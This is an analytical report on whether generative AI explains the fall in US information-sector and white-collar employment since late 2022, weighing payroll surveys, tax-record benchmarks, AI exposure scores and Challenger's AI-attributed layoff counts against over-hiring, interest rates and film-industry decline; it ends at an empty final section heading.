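# AI and job losses in software, media and other information work: the labour-market evidence

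## The information sector and how job losses to AI are measured

Employment in the US information sector has fallen since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The sector includes software publishers, film studios, broadcasters, telephone companies, data hosting and web services. Employers increasingly cite artificial intelligence as a reason for cutting staff. Economists disagree about who is losing this work, how much of the loss comes from AI, and where those people can go, partly because nobody counts jobs lost to AI directly. They infer the number from statistics that agencies and companies collect for other purposes, each of which leaves some people out.

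### What the sector includes

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile of the sector, *Information*, defines it as workplaces that produce and distribute information or cultural products, provide the means to transmit them, or process data. These businesses have little in common. The bureau's list of industries, *Sector 51*, includes film and sound recording; newspaper, magazine, book and software publishing; radio and television stations, streaming services and social networks; telecommunications, web hosting and data processing; and web search portals, libraries and archives.

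The information sector had about 2.74 million jobs in September 2026. Many of them involve neither programming nor writing. In 2025 the sector employed roughly 107,000 customer service representatives and 94,000 people who install or repair telecommunications equipment. The total can therefore fall because a phone company closes call centres or a studio makes fewer films, as well as because a software firm needs fewer junior programmers.

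The categories within the sector also change. The Census Bureau (2024) explains that the older rules grouped online-only newspapers with web search portals, separately from newspapers that also printed. The 2022 revision put all newspapers together and merged broadcasting with parts of another group. Anyone comparing newspaper jobs across that revision has to check that the older figures follow the new rules, or some of the change will come from reclassification.

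Official statistics classify jobs by workplace, regardless of what the individual worker does. Statisticians assign each establishment to an industry by its principal activity, according to the technical note in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026). A developer at a bank therefore counts under finance. A developer at a firm that builds software for clients counts under computer systems design, which the Bureau groups with law firms and architects in professional services. Computer systems design had about 2.58 million jobs in 2025, including self-employed people, according to *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*, a series in FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. It is nearly as large as the whole information sector.

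Software developers held about 1.7 million jobs in 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, 29% worked in computer systems design, 11% in finance and insurance, 10% (perhaps 170,000) at software publishers, 8% in manufacturing and 6% in company head offices. A fall in information-sector jobs therefore does not necessarily mean a fall in software developer jobs, or vice versa.

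### How AI can remove jobs and add them

The most obvious way AI can cause job losses is through layoffs, when an employer finds that software now does a person's work and dismisses that person. Economists call this displacement.

Employers can also shrink without dismissing anyone. People quit and retire all the time, and a firm that stops replacing them gets smaller. The information sector's own numbers from the summer of 2026 show how this works. In June its employers hired 86,000 people while 92,000 left. In August they hired 42,000 while 74,000 left, on preliminary figures. Fewer people left in August than in June, yet the sector shrank faster, because hiring had halved. (Single months are noisy. The separate survey behind the monthly jobs report put the August loss at 21,000, not 32,000.)

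A hiring freeze and layoffs can produce the same employment total but affect different people. A freeze protects current employees and shuts out people looking for a first job, while layoffs take jobs from people who have them, as Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

A third route is through customers' use of AI, and it does not require the employer to use AI. If readers take their answers from a chatbot and stop visiting a news site, the site loses advertising and cuts staff. If a business writes its own booking tool with an AI model and cancels a software subscription, the software company has less money for salaries. The people who lose their jobs may include an advertising salesperson or an office manager whose tasks no AI system could do.

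But AI can also raise employment. Suppose it halves the labour needed to build a website, and the price falls by half. If customers then order twice as many websites, employment in the trade stays the same, and if they order more than that, it rises. AI also creates new tasks, such as checking models' output or fitting models into a company's systems. Companies building AI also spend heavily on data centres, which need electricians and pipefitters, though laid-off copy editors usually aren't trained in those trades.

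Official forecasters expect AI to raise employment in some occupations and lower it in others. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects that employment will rise 33.5% over the decade for data scientists and fall 5.5% for customer service representatives. Such forecasts deserve some suspicion. Economists at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, point out that the government's occupational forecasts have usually got the direction right but have added little predictive value beyond extending past trends. They also cite a well-known attempt to identify jobs that could move abroad, which marked about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs were still growing healthily.

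### Where the numbers come from

Most headlines about the sector's job losses are based on the establishment survey. Every month the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects payroll records from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, whose worksites hold about 26% of all nonfarm payroll jobs. The survey is the best quick guide to industry totals, but the published figures are not broken down by occupation or age, so they don't show whether the jobs lost belonged to young programmers or to receptionists. The survey also omits self-employed people who have not incorporated a business. This matters in media, where a magazine can drop all its freelancers without any change in its payroll jobs. The Bureau also notes that the survey counts jobs rather than people, unlike the household survey, so someone on two payrolls is counted twice.

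Early estimates are also unreliable. The bureau first reported a national gain of 29,000 jobs for September 2026, then raised the estimate to 60,000, and finally cut it to 3,000 in the November edition of *The Employment Situation* (2026).

The household survey (the Current Population Survey) fills some of these gaps. It covers about 60,000 households a month, records each person's occupation and age, and includes the self-employed. However, it samples few people in any one occupation. About one in a hundred employed Americans is a developer, so a month's sample probably includes several hundred developers, and far fewer aged 22 to 25. The unemployment rate among people who last worked in the information sector was 5.1% in June 2026, 6.7% in July, 5.7% in August and 7.1% in September, but their prospects are unlikely to have changed that much from month to month. Researchers pool many months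 of data to get steadier figures. October 2025 is missing because the federal government shutdown stopped data collection.

Nearly all employers must file unemployment-insurance tax records with their state, so these records give a nearly complete count of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) uses the resulting quarterly census to correct the establishment survey once a year. The census takes months to appear, and the bureau scheduled the figures for the first quarter of 2026 for 28 August. A related set of records, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, adds workers' ages and counts of hires and separations but, like the census, reports by industry and not by occupation.

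The way these records count short jobs also explains some disagreements in the literature. A person who starts and leaves a job within the same quarter adds one hire and one separation but nothing to employment. As Meng and Chen found, researchers who count every hire and those who count only people still employed at the quarter's end can attribute different shares of the same fall in jobs to weak hiring and departures.

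The government estimates employment by occupation from a large survey of employers. The May 2025 estimates in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) pool six rounds of responses, the oldest from November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. Because they combine old and new responses, the estimates will be slow to show a sudden drop in employment. The survey also leaves out the self-employed.

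Private payroll records are available sooner and in more detail than official statistics. Companies that run payroll for other firms record each worker's job title, age and employer every month. The best-known study in this field, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from one such company, ADP, to show employment weakening among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI. But a payroll company's clients are not a random sample of employers, and a worker who moves to a firm with a different payroll provider drops out of the records just as someone who loses a job does.

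Job postings show employers' hiring plans before any hiring happens, often with daily data. However, one advert may represent ten openings or none, and many firms fill jobs without advertising. Postings also fall when fewer people quit, because employers have fewer vacancies to refill, so they can fall even in a field where nobody is losing work.

Layoff announcements are the only one of these sources in which employers give a reason for the cuts. They record planned cuts, which may fall in another country, be spread over two years or never happen. Small firms seldom announce layoffs, and announcements don't cover vacancies left unfilled. Companies also choose which reason to give, and investors may respond better to AI than to an admission that the company hired too many people in 2021.

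### What an exposure score measures

No official source records whether AI contributed to job losses. Researchers therefore score each occupation by its exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or is already being used to do. They then look at whether occupations with high scores fare worse.

The most widely used AI exposure scores date from 2023, when Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, scored the tasks that a US government database lists for each occupation. According to Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) in *AI Exposure Scores*, a task counted as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Both people and a language model made the ratings. Tasks that need only the model get full weight, and those that also need extra software get half. On these scores, 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks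 exposed, and 19% had at least half.

The Eloundou score is a judgement about what could happen, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, built a score from what people do with Claude. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a task scores 0 if it makes up less than 0.0025% of the work-related use they examined, or if its Eloundou score is below a half. Any other task scores 0.5 plus half the share of its use that is automated, meaning that the user hands the task over instead of working on it with the model.

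Take an invented job, a web editor with a 40-hour week, and suppose that readers' use of Claude looks as follows.

| Task | Hours | Could a model halve the time? | Observed use | Score from use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing headlines and summaries | 8 | Yes, alone: 1 | Common, 60% automated | 0.8 |
| Correcting copy | 12 | Yes, alone: 1 | Common, 20% automated | 0.6 |
| Checking facts in the archive | 8 | Yes, with added software: 0.5 | Below the threshold | 0 |
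| Talking to contributors | 12 | No: 0 | None | 0 |

Weighting by hours, the first method gives (8 + 12 + 4) ÷ 40, or 0.60, and the second gives (6.4 + 7.2) ÷ 40, or 0.34. Without weights, an occasional task would count as much as a constant one, as *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) observes. If a newer model could search the archive unaided, the first score would rise to 0.70 even though the editor's week had not changed. Similarly, when researchers rescored tasks for *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), some that used to need added software no longer did. They recommend treating any exposure score as specific to the date it was made.

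Neither number is the chance that the editor will be out of work, because the publisher might publish more articles, choose not to replace the next person who leaves, or ignore the tools.

The scores are also less reliable than they look. Lund and colleagues report a 2026 attempt to repeat the Eloundou scoring with three newer models, whose average exposure scores differed 3.6-fold. The models disagreed most over supervisors and jobs that mix mental with physical work. Scores based on Claude's usage logs leave out people who use a rival system. They are also not an independent check on the Eloundou scores, because those scores determine which tasks can count.

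### Comparing before and after November 2022

Suppose employment in occupations highly exposed to AI has fallen 6% since November 2022. That alone is weak evidence that AI caused the fall, because interest rates rose sharply over the same period and the pandemic hiring boom ended. So researchers also look at less exposed occupations. If employment in those grew 2%, the gap is 8 percentage points, which excludes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally.

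The comparison assumes that the two groups would have moved in step without AI. A pre-trend, meaning a gap that was already widening before November 2022, is a reason to doubt that. If exposed occupations had been falling behind by 2 points a year since 2019, three more years of that trend would account for 6 of the 8 points. Researchers therefore check whether the gap was stable before then. If it was not, they can subtract the earlier trend, but this assumes the trend would have continued at the same pace. A stable gap supports the comparison but does not rule out other causes. Borrowing became more expensive at nearly the same time as ChatGPT was released, which may have hurt software firms, many of which had grown on cheap loans, more than it hurt hospitals.

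A gap in employment growth between exposed and unexposed groups also doesn't show how many jobs were lost. If each group has 1,000 workers and 50 people move from the exposed group to the unexposed one, the first shrinks by 5% and the second grows by 5%. The gap is then 10 percentage points, even though nobody is unemployed.

Many studies also compare age groups to test whether young workers in exposed jobs fared worse than older workers in the same jobs. Meng and Chen did this with the quarterly records, comparing ages 22–24 with 35–44 in 21 states. By the end of 2025, employment of the young in exposed industries, relative to other industries and to older workers, was about 16% lower than before ChatGPT. Using the same calculation, they found falls of about 15% and 18% for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, before generative AI existed. In those earlier periods, exposed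 industries also shed older workers, whereas this time employment of older workers in those industries seems to have risen slightly, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

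## The fall in US information-sector employment since 2022

The information sector's payrolls peaked at 3,115,000 jobs in November 2022. The news outlet Axios reported that the sector had lost about 370,000 of those jobs, or 12%, by August 2026. The November 2026 jobs report put the total at 2.74 million, up 1,000 from the previous month and down 109,000 (about 4%) from a year earlier. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026), a post by the financial blogger Wolf Richter, notes that this takes the sector back to its 2015 size.

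The pace of job losses has been uneven. According to FRED's *All Employees, Information (USINFO)*, the sector had 2,877,000 jobs in January 2025, about 238,000 fewer than in November 2022, an average loss of 9,000 a month. Losses then slowed to about 3,000 a month until November 2025, rose to about 11,000 a month until August 2026, and nearly stopped in autumn 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calculates that a change in information jobs has to exceed about 15,000 in a month, or about 40,000 in a year, to stand out from sampling error. The yearly fall is well above the yearly threshold.

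### A correction due in February 2027

The figures above also leave out the next yearly correction from employers' tax records, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics will not add to the official series until February 2027. The bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) found that the information sector had 87,000 more jobs in March 2026 than the survey had estimated. This 3% gap is the largest percentage correction for any major sector.

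The correction measures error that built up between March 2025 and March 2026. The published series fell by about 86,000 jobs between January 2025 and March 2026, so adding back 87,000 would erase that fall. It would also reduce the loss since the 2022 peak from about 376,000 to about 289,000, or 9%. If the error built up evenly, the loss over the year to November 2026 would be nearer 80,000 than 109,000.

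The previous correction went the other way. In December 2025 FRED showed 2,915,000 information jobs for November 2025, and the figure for that month is now 2,848,000. Employment has clearly fallen since 2022, but the size of the fall is uncertain by tens of thousands of jobs. The apparent plunge in the winter of 2025–26, the period people most often cite as evidence of AI's effect, is much less certain.

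### Which industries lost the jobs

The table compares the past year with the whole period since the peak. The first two columns of figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' October 2026 jobs report. The last column uses the breakdown in *ChatGPT and Tech Jobs* (Cloud Y, 2026), a post on the economics site EconReporter, with the remainder calculated from the sector's total.

| Industry | Jobs, October 2026 | Change since October 2025 | Change, November 2022 to August 2026 |
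|---|---|---|---|
| Film and sound recording | 328,400 | −19,600 (−5.6%) | −126,300 |
| Telecommunications | 559,100 | −35,000 (−5.9%) | −96,500 |
| Publishing, including software | 880,000 | −23,500 (−2.6%) | −82,700 |
| Broadcasting and content providers | 327,600 | −15,200 (−4.4%) | about −65,000, with the next two rows |
| Data processing and web hosting | 454,800 | −25,900 (−5.4%) | |
| Web search, libraries, archives | 184,300 | +600 (+0.3%) | |
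| Whole sector | 2,734,000 | −119,000 (−4.2%) | about −370,000 |

Film and sound account for about a third of the loss, though they had only about one in seven of the sector's jobs at the peak, and they have shed more than a quarter of their workforce. Telecommunications accounts for another quarter of the loss. Like traditional publishing, it had been shrinking for years before language models were in public use. The publishing row is hard to interpret because it combines newspapers, which were in long decline, with software companies, which had been hiring rapidly.

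Employment in data hosting began to fall later. Hosting, broadcasting and web search together lost about 65,000 jobs between the peak and August 2026. More than half of those losses came in the last ten months, mostly in hosting. Hosting lost these jobs during a boom in data-centre construction, which suggests that a company can add much computing capacity without adding many staff to run it. Employment in web search, the business that chatbots compete with most directly, held steady over the year, although that category also includes libraries.

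Excluding film and telecommunications, the sector lost about 147,000 jobs, or 40% of the total decline. These are the losses that AI could most plausibly explain, by replacing staff or making new hires unnecessary. The figure is a generous estimate of AI's effect, because it includes losses at newspapers that would have shrunk anyway and at software firms cutting staff they hired in 2021. However, it excludes call-centre jobs at phone companies, some of which AI may have replaced.

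### The timing of ChatGPT

Cloud Y's post responds to a widely shared online chart in which information employment turns down just as ChatGPT appears. Employment peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the establishment survey counts people on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th, and the release came on the 30th. The peak therefore predates ChatGPT by more than two weeks, and the first lower reading, for December, came about two weeks after the release. No employer reorganises that fast, so whatever caused the decline was already under way.

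AI may still have kept the decline going. If so, losses should have grown as the tools improved, but nearly two thirds of the loss had come by January 2025, and losses were slowest that year. The faster losses in 2026 fit better, but some of them fall in months that the coming correction covers. After March 2026, when the correction ends, the sector lost about 50,000 more jobs, nearly all of them by August. An AI effect is most plausible in these losses, which make up about a seventh of the total.

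### Over-hiring and interest rates

Richter attributes the first part of the decline to companies cutting back after a hiring spree, with AI becoming a factor later. Employment did surge, with annual averages in Plunkett Research's *Employment in Selected Information & Entertainment Industries* falling from 2,864,000 jobs in 2019 to 2,721,000 in 2020, then rising to 3,074,000 in 2022. The November 2022 peak was about 250,000 above the 2019 average, so a return to that average would account for about two thirds of the jobs lost since the peak.

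The remaining third is mostly in film. Film and sound had about 438,000 jobs in 2019 and have 110,000 fewer now. Employment in the rest of the sector has barely changed, from about 2,426,000 jobs in 2019 to 2,406,000 in October 2026. These comparisons are rough because the 2019 figures come from an older edition of the data. After the coming correction, the sector outside film could well be larger than it was before the pandemic.

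On this evidence, over-hiring explains the job losses outside film rather well. It explains less well why the sector has no more jobs than it had in 2019. The sector added about 25,000 jobs between 2018 and 2019, and seven more years at that pace would have brought it to about 3.04 million, 300,000 more than it has now. One year's growth is weak evidence of a trend, but a sector that sells software and streaming video to a growing economy would normally be expected to add jobs over seven years.

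The timing of the fall is consistent with higher interest rates as a cause. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before the sector's employment peaked. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) describes employers as still grappling with elevated rates.

Housebuilding depends on borrowed money more than almost any other business, so high interest rates should hurt it more than the information sector. Residential builders and their specialist contractors had 3.29 million jobs in October 2025 and 3.25 million a year later, a fall of 1.2%. Employment in the information sector, which includes web hosts, broadcasters and phone companies, fell 4.2% over the same period. Other factors also affect housebuilding, but one of them, a glut of new homes, should have made its losses worse. The comparison suggests that high rates were not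 the main cause of the information sector's decline in 2026. They probably matter more for the first two years of the decline than for the latest one.

### Streaming, production abroad and reclassification

The job losses in film need a separate explanation, and the leading candidates are the end of the streaming boom and the movement of shoots out of the United States. Film and sound had 299,000 jobs in 2020, 444,000 in 2022 and 381,000 in 2023, according to FRED's annual series *Full-time and part-time employees*. In FRED's monthly series, *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*, employment fell from 426,900 in May 2023 to 390,000 in August, as first writers and then actors went on strike. By then the industry had lost nearly half the jobs it would lose by August 2026, and no studio could yet generate usable footage with AI. Employment did not recover in 2024, which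 suggests that studios were making fewer shows and had not just paused production.

The effect of production moving abroad is harder to estimate. The survey counts only jobs in the United States, so a series that moves its shoot to another country lowers the count just as a cancelled series does. Film employment is also difficult to measure, probably because productions hire crews for weeks at a time. When the bureau corrected its figures in February 2026, it cut its estimate of film employment in October 2025 from 390,000 to 348,000. Film accounted for about two thirds of the cut to the whole sector.

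Another possibility, which Richter argues for, is that many of these workers now do similar work at workplaces the government classifies under other industries. This is possible, but Richter gives no figures, and the most obvious destination, computer systems design, which covers firms that write software for clients, lost 25,600 jobs in the year to October 2026. Management and technical consulting gained 45,700 jobs and scientific research gained 18,200. Even if former information workers had filled all of those jobs, about 55,000 of the sector's losses would remain unexplained.

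The tax records are also evidence against it. If employers had been moving workers out of information and the survey had missed the change, the tax records should have shown fewer information jobs than the survey and more jobs in professional and business services. Instead, the preliminary correction raised information employment by 87,000 and lowered professional and business services employment by 76,000.

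### The precedent of the dot-com bust

An earlier decline in the sector's employment lasted about a decade, according to Wolf Street. It began about a year after share prices started to collapse in March 2000. The present decline is four years old.

The length of the present decline is weak evidence about which technology, if any, is behind it. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* accepts that companies were correcting for excess hiring, but treats more than three years of shrinking headcount as a sign of something deeper. After 2001 the sector shrank for a decade, three times as long, without generative AI. The dot-com decline wasn't only a correction for over-hiring either. The internet was taking readers and advertising from print, and phone companies needed fewer people to run their networks. A fall that long is what one might expect when a hiring bubble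 bursts in an industry that technology is also reshaping.

### Office work beyond the information sector

The fall in information jobs is a small part of a broader weakness in office employment. The same Axios article draws on the work of Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, who calls finance, insurance, information and professional and business services the "white-collar core" of the economy. Employment in these industries also peaked in November 2022 and has since fallen 1.9%, while private employment elsewhere has risen 4.1%. They added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019 but have lost an average of 191,000 a year in the past three years, even as their output grew.

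The information sector has less than a tenth of these jobs but accounts for roughly half of the net decline. Employment in the other industries has mostly stalled.

Axios describes a sequence in which several causes could have contributed to the job losses. Companies found in 2023 that they had hired too many people and cut back. They then streamlined their work, found that they could manage with smaller teams, and kept trimming. In 2025 and 2026 they began to see savings from AI, or to expect them. This account is plausible, and it would explain why economists have such trouble dating AI's contribution, because a firm that learned to run with fewer people in 2023 may credit AI for that ability in 2026.

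Finance has recently begun losing jobs too. Finance and information together lost an average of 28,000 jobs a month in early 2026, while the whole economy was adding about 113,000, according to a Bloomberg story in the trade magazine Carrier Management (2026). Finance is clearly vulnerable because about a quarter of its jobs are in office and administrative support, including bank tellers and claims processors. The two sectors' combined losses have since slowed to about 17,000 over the three months to November, or fewer than 6,000 a month. The correction due in February also adds 85,000 jobs to finance. Spread over the year to March 2026, the corrections for both sectors come to about 14,000 jobs a month, half of the 28,000 monthly loss that Bloomberg reported.

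Economists quoted in the Bloomberg story were cautious. Pooja Sriram of Barclays thought some firms were cutting costs because they had committed so much money to AI. If so, AI would be causing job losses without doing anyone's work. Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, saw no unusual rise in finance layoffs and thought any effect might be showing up first in slower hiring. The strongest sign of an effect came from California, where researchers at the California Policy Lab found persistently elevated unemployment claims from AI-exposed workers in information and professional services, though no widespread rise across the state.

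### Eighteen exposed occupations

Occupational figures should be more informative than industry totals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has classed 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in total, as exposed to AI. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reported that employment in these occupations fell 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%. The occupations are varied and, according to Gizmodo, include models, sales engineers, procurement clerks, credit checkers, customer service representatives and several kinds of secretary.

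Customer service representatives lost 130,180 jobs over the year, or 4.8%, according to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper. All 18 occupations together lost only about 20,000 jobs (0.2% of 10 million), so the other 17 must have gained about 110,000 between them. That is growth of about 1.5%, faster than employment as a whole.

That does not rule out an AI effect, because medical secretaries are a second outlier that moves the average the other way. Their employment is growing quickly as health care expands, and the group's average is worse without them. Employment of general secretaries fell by 31,030 (1.8%), and that of sales representatives for non-technical wholesale and manufactured goods fell by 28,670 (2.3%). The figures suggest that call-centre work is shrinking fast, that routine secretarial and sales work is shrinking slowly, and that the average for the 18 occupations depends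 on which large one is left out. These estimates would also be slow to show any sudden drop.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The most ambitious estimate, which counts jobs that never appeared, comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. It concludes that the economy is short of 1.5 million white-collar jobs. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million.

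About 700,000 of the gap is a fall in white-collar employment since April 2023. The other 800,000 is growth that would have occurred if the old trend had continued. The report suggests that employers are failing to hire rather than laying people off, and acknowledges that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap.

The estimated shortfall depends heavily on the years used for the trend. The earlier Axios article reports that continuing the hiring pattern of 2010–19 would leave a shortfall of 2.3 million jobs. It seems to cover the same group of industries, since finance and insurance, information, and professional and business services together had about 32 million jobs in October 2026. The estimates differ because a trend that starts in 2005 includes the Great Recession's job losses of 2008–09, which flatten it, while one that starts in 2010 begins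 near the low point and covers only the recovery.

| Yardstick | Jobs there "should" be | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2010–19 continued | about 34.2 million | 2.3 million |
| Growth of 2005–19 continued | about 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| April 2023 level, no growth | about 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| End of 2019 level, no growth | 30 to 31 million | none |

The last row is a rough back-calculation from the 569,000 jobs a year that these industries added in the 2010s. It implies that they still employ more people than they did before the pandemic. The trend from 2005 seems the better of the two because it covers a full business cycle rather than only a recovery. Neither trend can show what employment would have been without AI. That would require knowing how far borrowing costs and pandemic hiring had already moved employment in these industries away from its earlier trend.

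Both trends also assume that workers would have been available. Employers across the economy added an average of only 67,000 jobs a month in the year to October 2026, according to the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, yet unemployment fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November. This suggests that the supply of workers is growing slowly, in which case some of the jobs may be missing because there were fewer people to fill them.

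The "white-collar" group appears to be defined by industry rather than occupation. Its professional and business services jobs include about 2.3 million at firms that clean and maintain buildings, a million in security and investigation, and half a million in waste management. Such firms account for about one in eight of the group's jobs, and language models have little effect on how many people they need.

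## Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The best-known count of layoff announcements comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts announced by US-based employers and sorts them by the reason each employer gave. It has listed AI as a separate reason since May 2023.

Employers gave AI as a reason for 20,992 job cuts in November 2026, up from 1,265 in October, according to the trade magazine Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That was 28% of the month's 75,321 cuts. Only "market and economic conditions" accounted for more, with 25,107. In the first 11 months of 2026, employers attributed 142,393 of 692,510 cuts to AI, or 21%. That is two thirds of the 214,218 AI-attributed cuts recorded since 2023.

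Technology companies have announced 178,450 job cuts for all reasons in 2026, more than any other industry (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Challenger's "technology" category is not the same as the government's information sector, and Challenger lists telecommunications, media and financial technology separately.

### How Challenger compiles the count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas compiles its monthly totals of job cuts from employers' announcements and, according to the exchange operator CME Group (2026), from state labour departments' records of mass layoffs. Each total covers a few hundred announcements. The firm's *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) reports nearly 450 in a month with 153,074 cuts, an average of about 340 jobs each.

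The count treats all these plans alike, whether the jobs will go next month or over several years, and whether the employer dismisses people, retires them early or leaves posts empty when they quit. It misses jobs that firms cut in small batches. Even so, Haver Analytics' *Challenger Layoffs Remained High* (2009), a note from a data company, found a 67% inverse correlation over the previous ten years between announced cuts and the change in payroll employment, both measured over three months. Total announced cuts therefore tracked the labour market, at least in that period. Far fewer cuts are attributed to AI, so a handful of employers can change that figure substantially.

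Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) counts each job cut under a single reason, and the cuts listed under the 15 reasons employers gave that month add up exactly to the total of 97,006. When a company blames weak sales, a merger and AI in the same letter, somebody at Challenger has to decide how to classify its cuts.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas has also changed its headings. Its *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 54,836 cuts for AI in 2025 and another 20,219 for "Technological Update (possibly AI)". By May 2026 the second heading had become "Technological Update (automation)" and included only 1,353 cuts for the year so far. Challenger calculates that AI-attributed cuts through November rose 160% from the same months of 2025. If all of the "possibly AI" cuts were counted as AI cuts, the rise would still be large, at about 90%, but part of the reported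 growth may come from how the firm sorts announcements.

### An uneven series

The monthly AI figures vary so much that one month's figure means little. The table rebuilds the series from successive Challenger totals, including those in Challenger, Gray & Christmas's *Challenger Job Cut Report September 2024* (2024), Fortune (2025) and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

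| Period | AI-attributed cuts | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| May–December 2023 | 4,247 | 531 |
| January–September 2024 | 12,742 | 1,416 |
| October–December 2024 | 0 | 0 |
| January–September 2025 | 17,375 | 1,931 |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 31,039 |
| November–December 2025 | 6,422 | 3,211 |
| January–May 2026 | 87,714 | 17,543 |
| June–July 2026 | 24,999 | 12,500 |
| August–October 2026 | 8,688 | 2,896 |
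| November 2026 | 20,992 | 20,992 |

Employers attributed 142 job cuts to AI in December 2025 and 38,579 in May 2026, the highest monthly total on record. The number had fallen sharply by August. These swings reflect the timing and wording of announcements by a few large employers, not changes in AI's ability to do office work. The monthly average rose around October 2025, and the rise is hard to attribute to chance alone, but the low counts in late summer 2026 are a reason not to infer a continuing upward trend.

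Technology accounted for 16,752 of the 16,989 job cuts that employers attributed to AI up to September 2024, but the cuts are no longer so concentrated there. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons in November 2026, their highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008. One of them, Allstate, cited AI.

### A 2030 target in a November total

The largest contribution to November's figure probably came from the consumer-products company Procter & Gamble. It gave AI as one reason for a plan to have 20% to 30% fewer product-supply staff by 2030. According to Blumenfeld's figures, consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Announced cuts in Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, rose to 15,790 from 1,380 in November 2025. Challenger lists a cut either at the site of the layoff or at the company's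 headquarters, depending on the announcement, so most of Ohio's increase of roughly 14,000 is probably due to P&G.

If Challenger counted one company's 14,000 cuts and attributed them to AI, they made up about two thirds of the month's AI total, and the rest of the country accounted for about 7,000. Spread evenly over four years, the cuts would come to fewer than 300 a month. The monthly count includes all of them at once, so it will not show them when the jobs are cut in 2028 or 2029.

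P&G may not need to dismiss many people either. Even the 30% target requires the workforce to shrink by only about 8.5% a year. Manufacturing workers quit at a rate of 1.4% a month in May 2026, or about 17% a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Staff at a large, well-paying company probably quit less often, but a firm with roughly average turnover could hit the target by leaving posts empty, some of which will be in other countries.

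### The share of all US layoffs

Employers attributed 121,401 announced job cuts to AI from January to October 2026. That equals about 0.7% of the roughly 17.1 million layoffs and discharges employers reported over the same months in the government's job-turnover survey, which also counts cuts they didn't announce. The survey's monthly figures come from YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges* (2026) for January, the Bureau of Labor Statistics for February to April, FRED's *Layoffs and Discharges* (2026) for May to September, and Carter (2026), in *Job Market*, for October.

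The share is lower still when counted from the start of 2023. FRED's yearly totals for 2023 to 2025 add up to 61.1 million layoffs, and this year's bring the total to about 78 million. Employers had attributed 193,000 cuts to AI by October, or 0.25% of that total.

That comparison rebuts the claim that AI is behind most American layoffs, but it doesn't estimate AI's true share. The 17.1 million layoffs include people fired for misconduct and people whose seasonal jobs ended. About half of private-sector layoffs in May 2026 took place at worksites with fewer than 50 people, which seldom announce layoffs. The cuts that Challenger counted up to October, for all reasons, equal only 3.6% of layoffs. AI could be behind many more layoffs at firms that Challenger never hears about, though restaurants and building contractors are less likely than software companies to be replacing people with language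 models.

The comparison is quite different for the information sector, whose employers laid off 219,000 people from February to May 2026. Employers in all industries attributed roughly 80,000 cuts to AI in those months, which would be more than a third of the sector's layoffs if every cut had fallen there and taken effect at once. But some cuts fell in other sectors, and not all took effect immediately. Financial technology companies alone announced 5,731 cuts in May, mostly citing AI, and the government counts many technology workers under other sectors. Even so, AI-attributed cuts are too numerous to ignore in this part of the economy.

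The timing gives some reason to doubt that AI caused the rise in information-sector layoffs. The sector had 53,000 layoffs in February, 60,000 in March, 55,000 in April and 51,000 in May, well above the 34,000 of May 2025. Layoffs had reached this level before employers announced most of the cuts they attributed to AI, which rose from roughly 5,000 in February to 38,579 in May. This does not rule out AI as a cause, because some of the announced cuts will have taken effect later.

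### What the companies said

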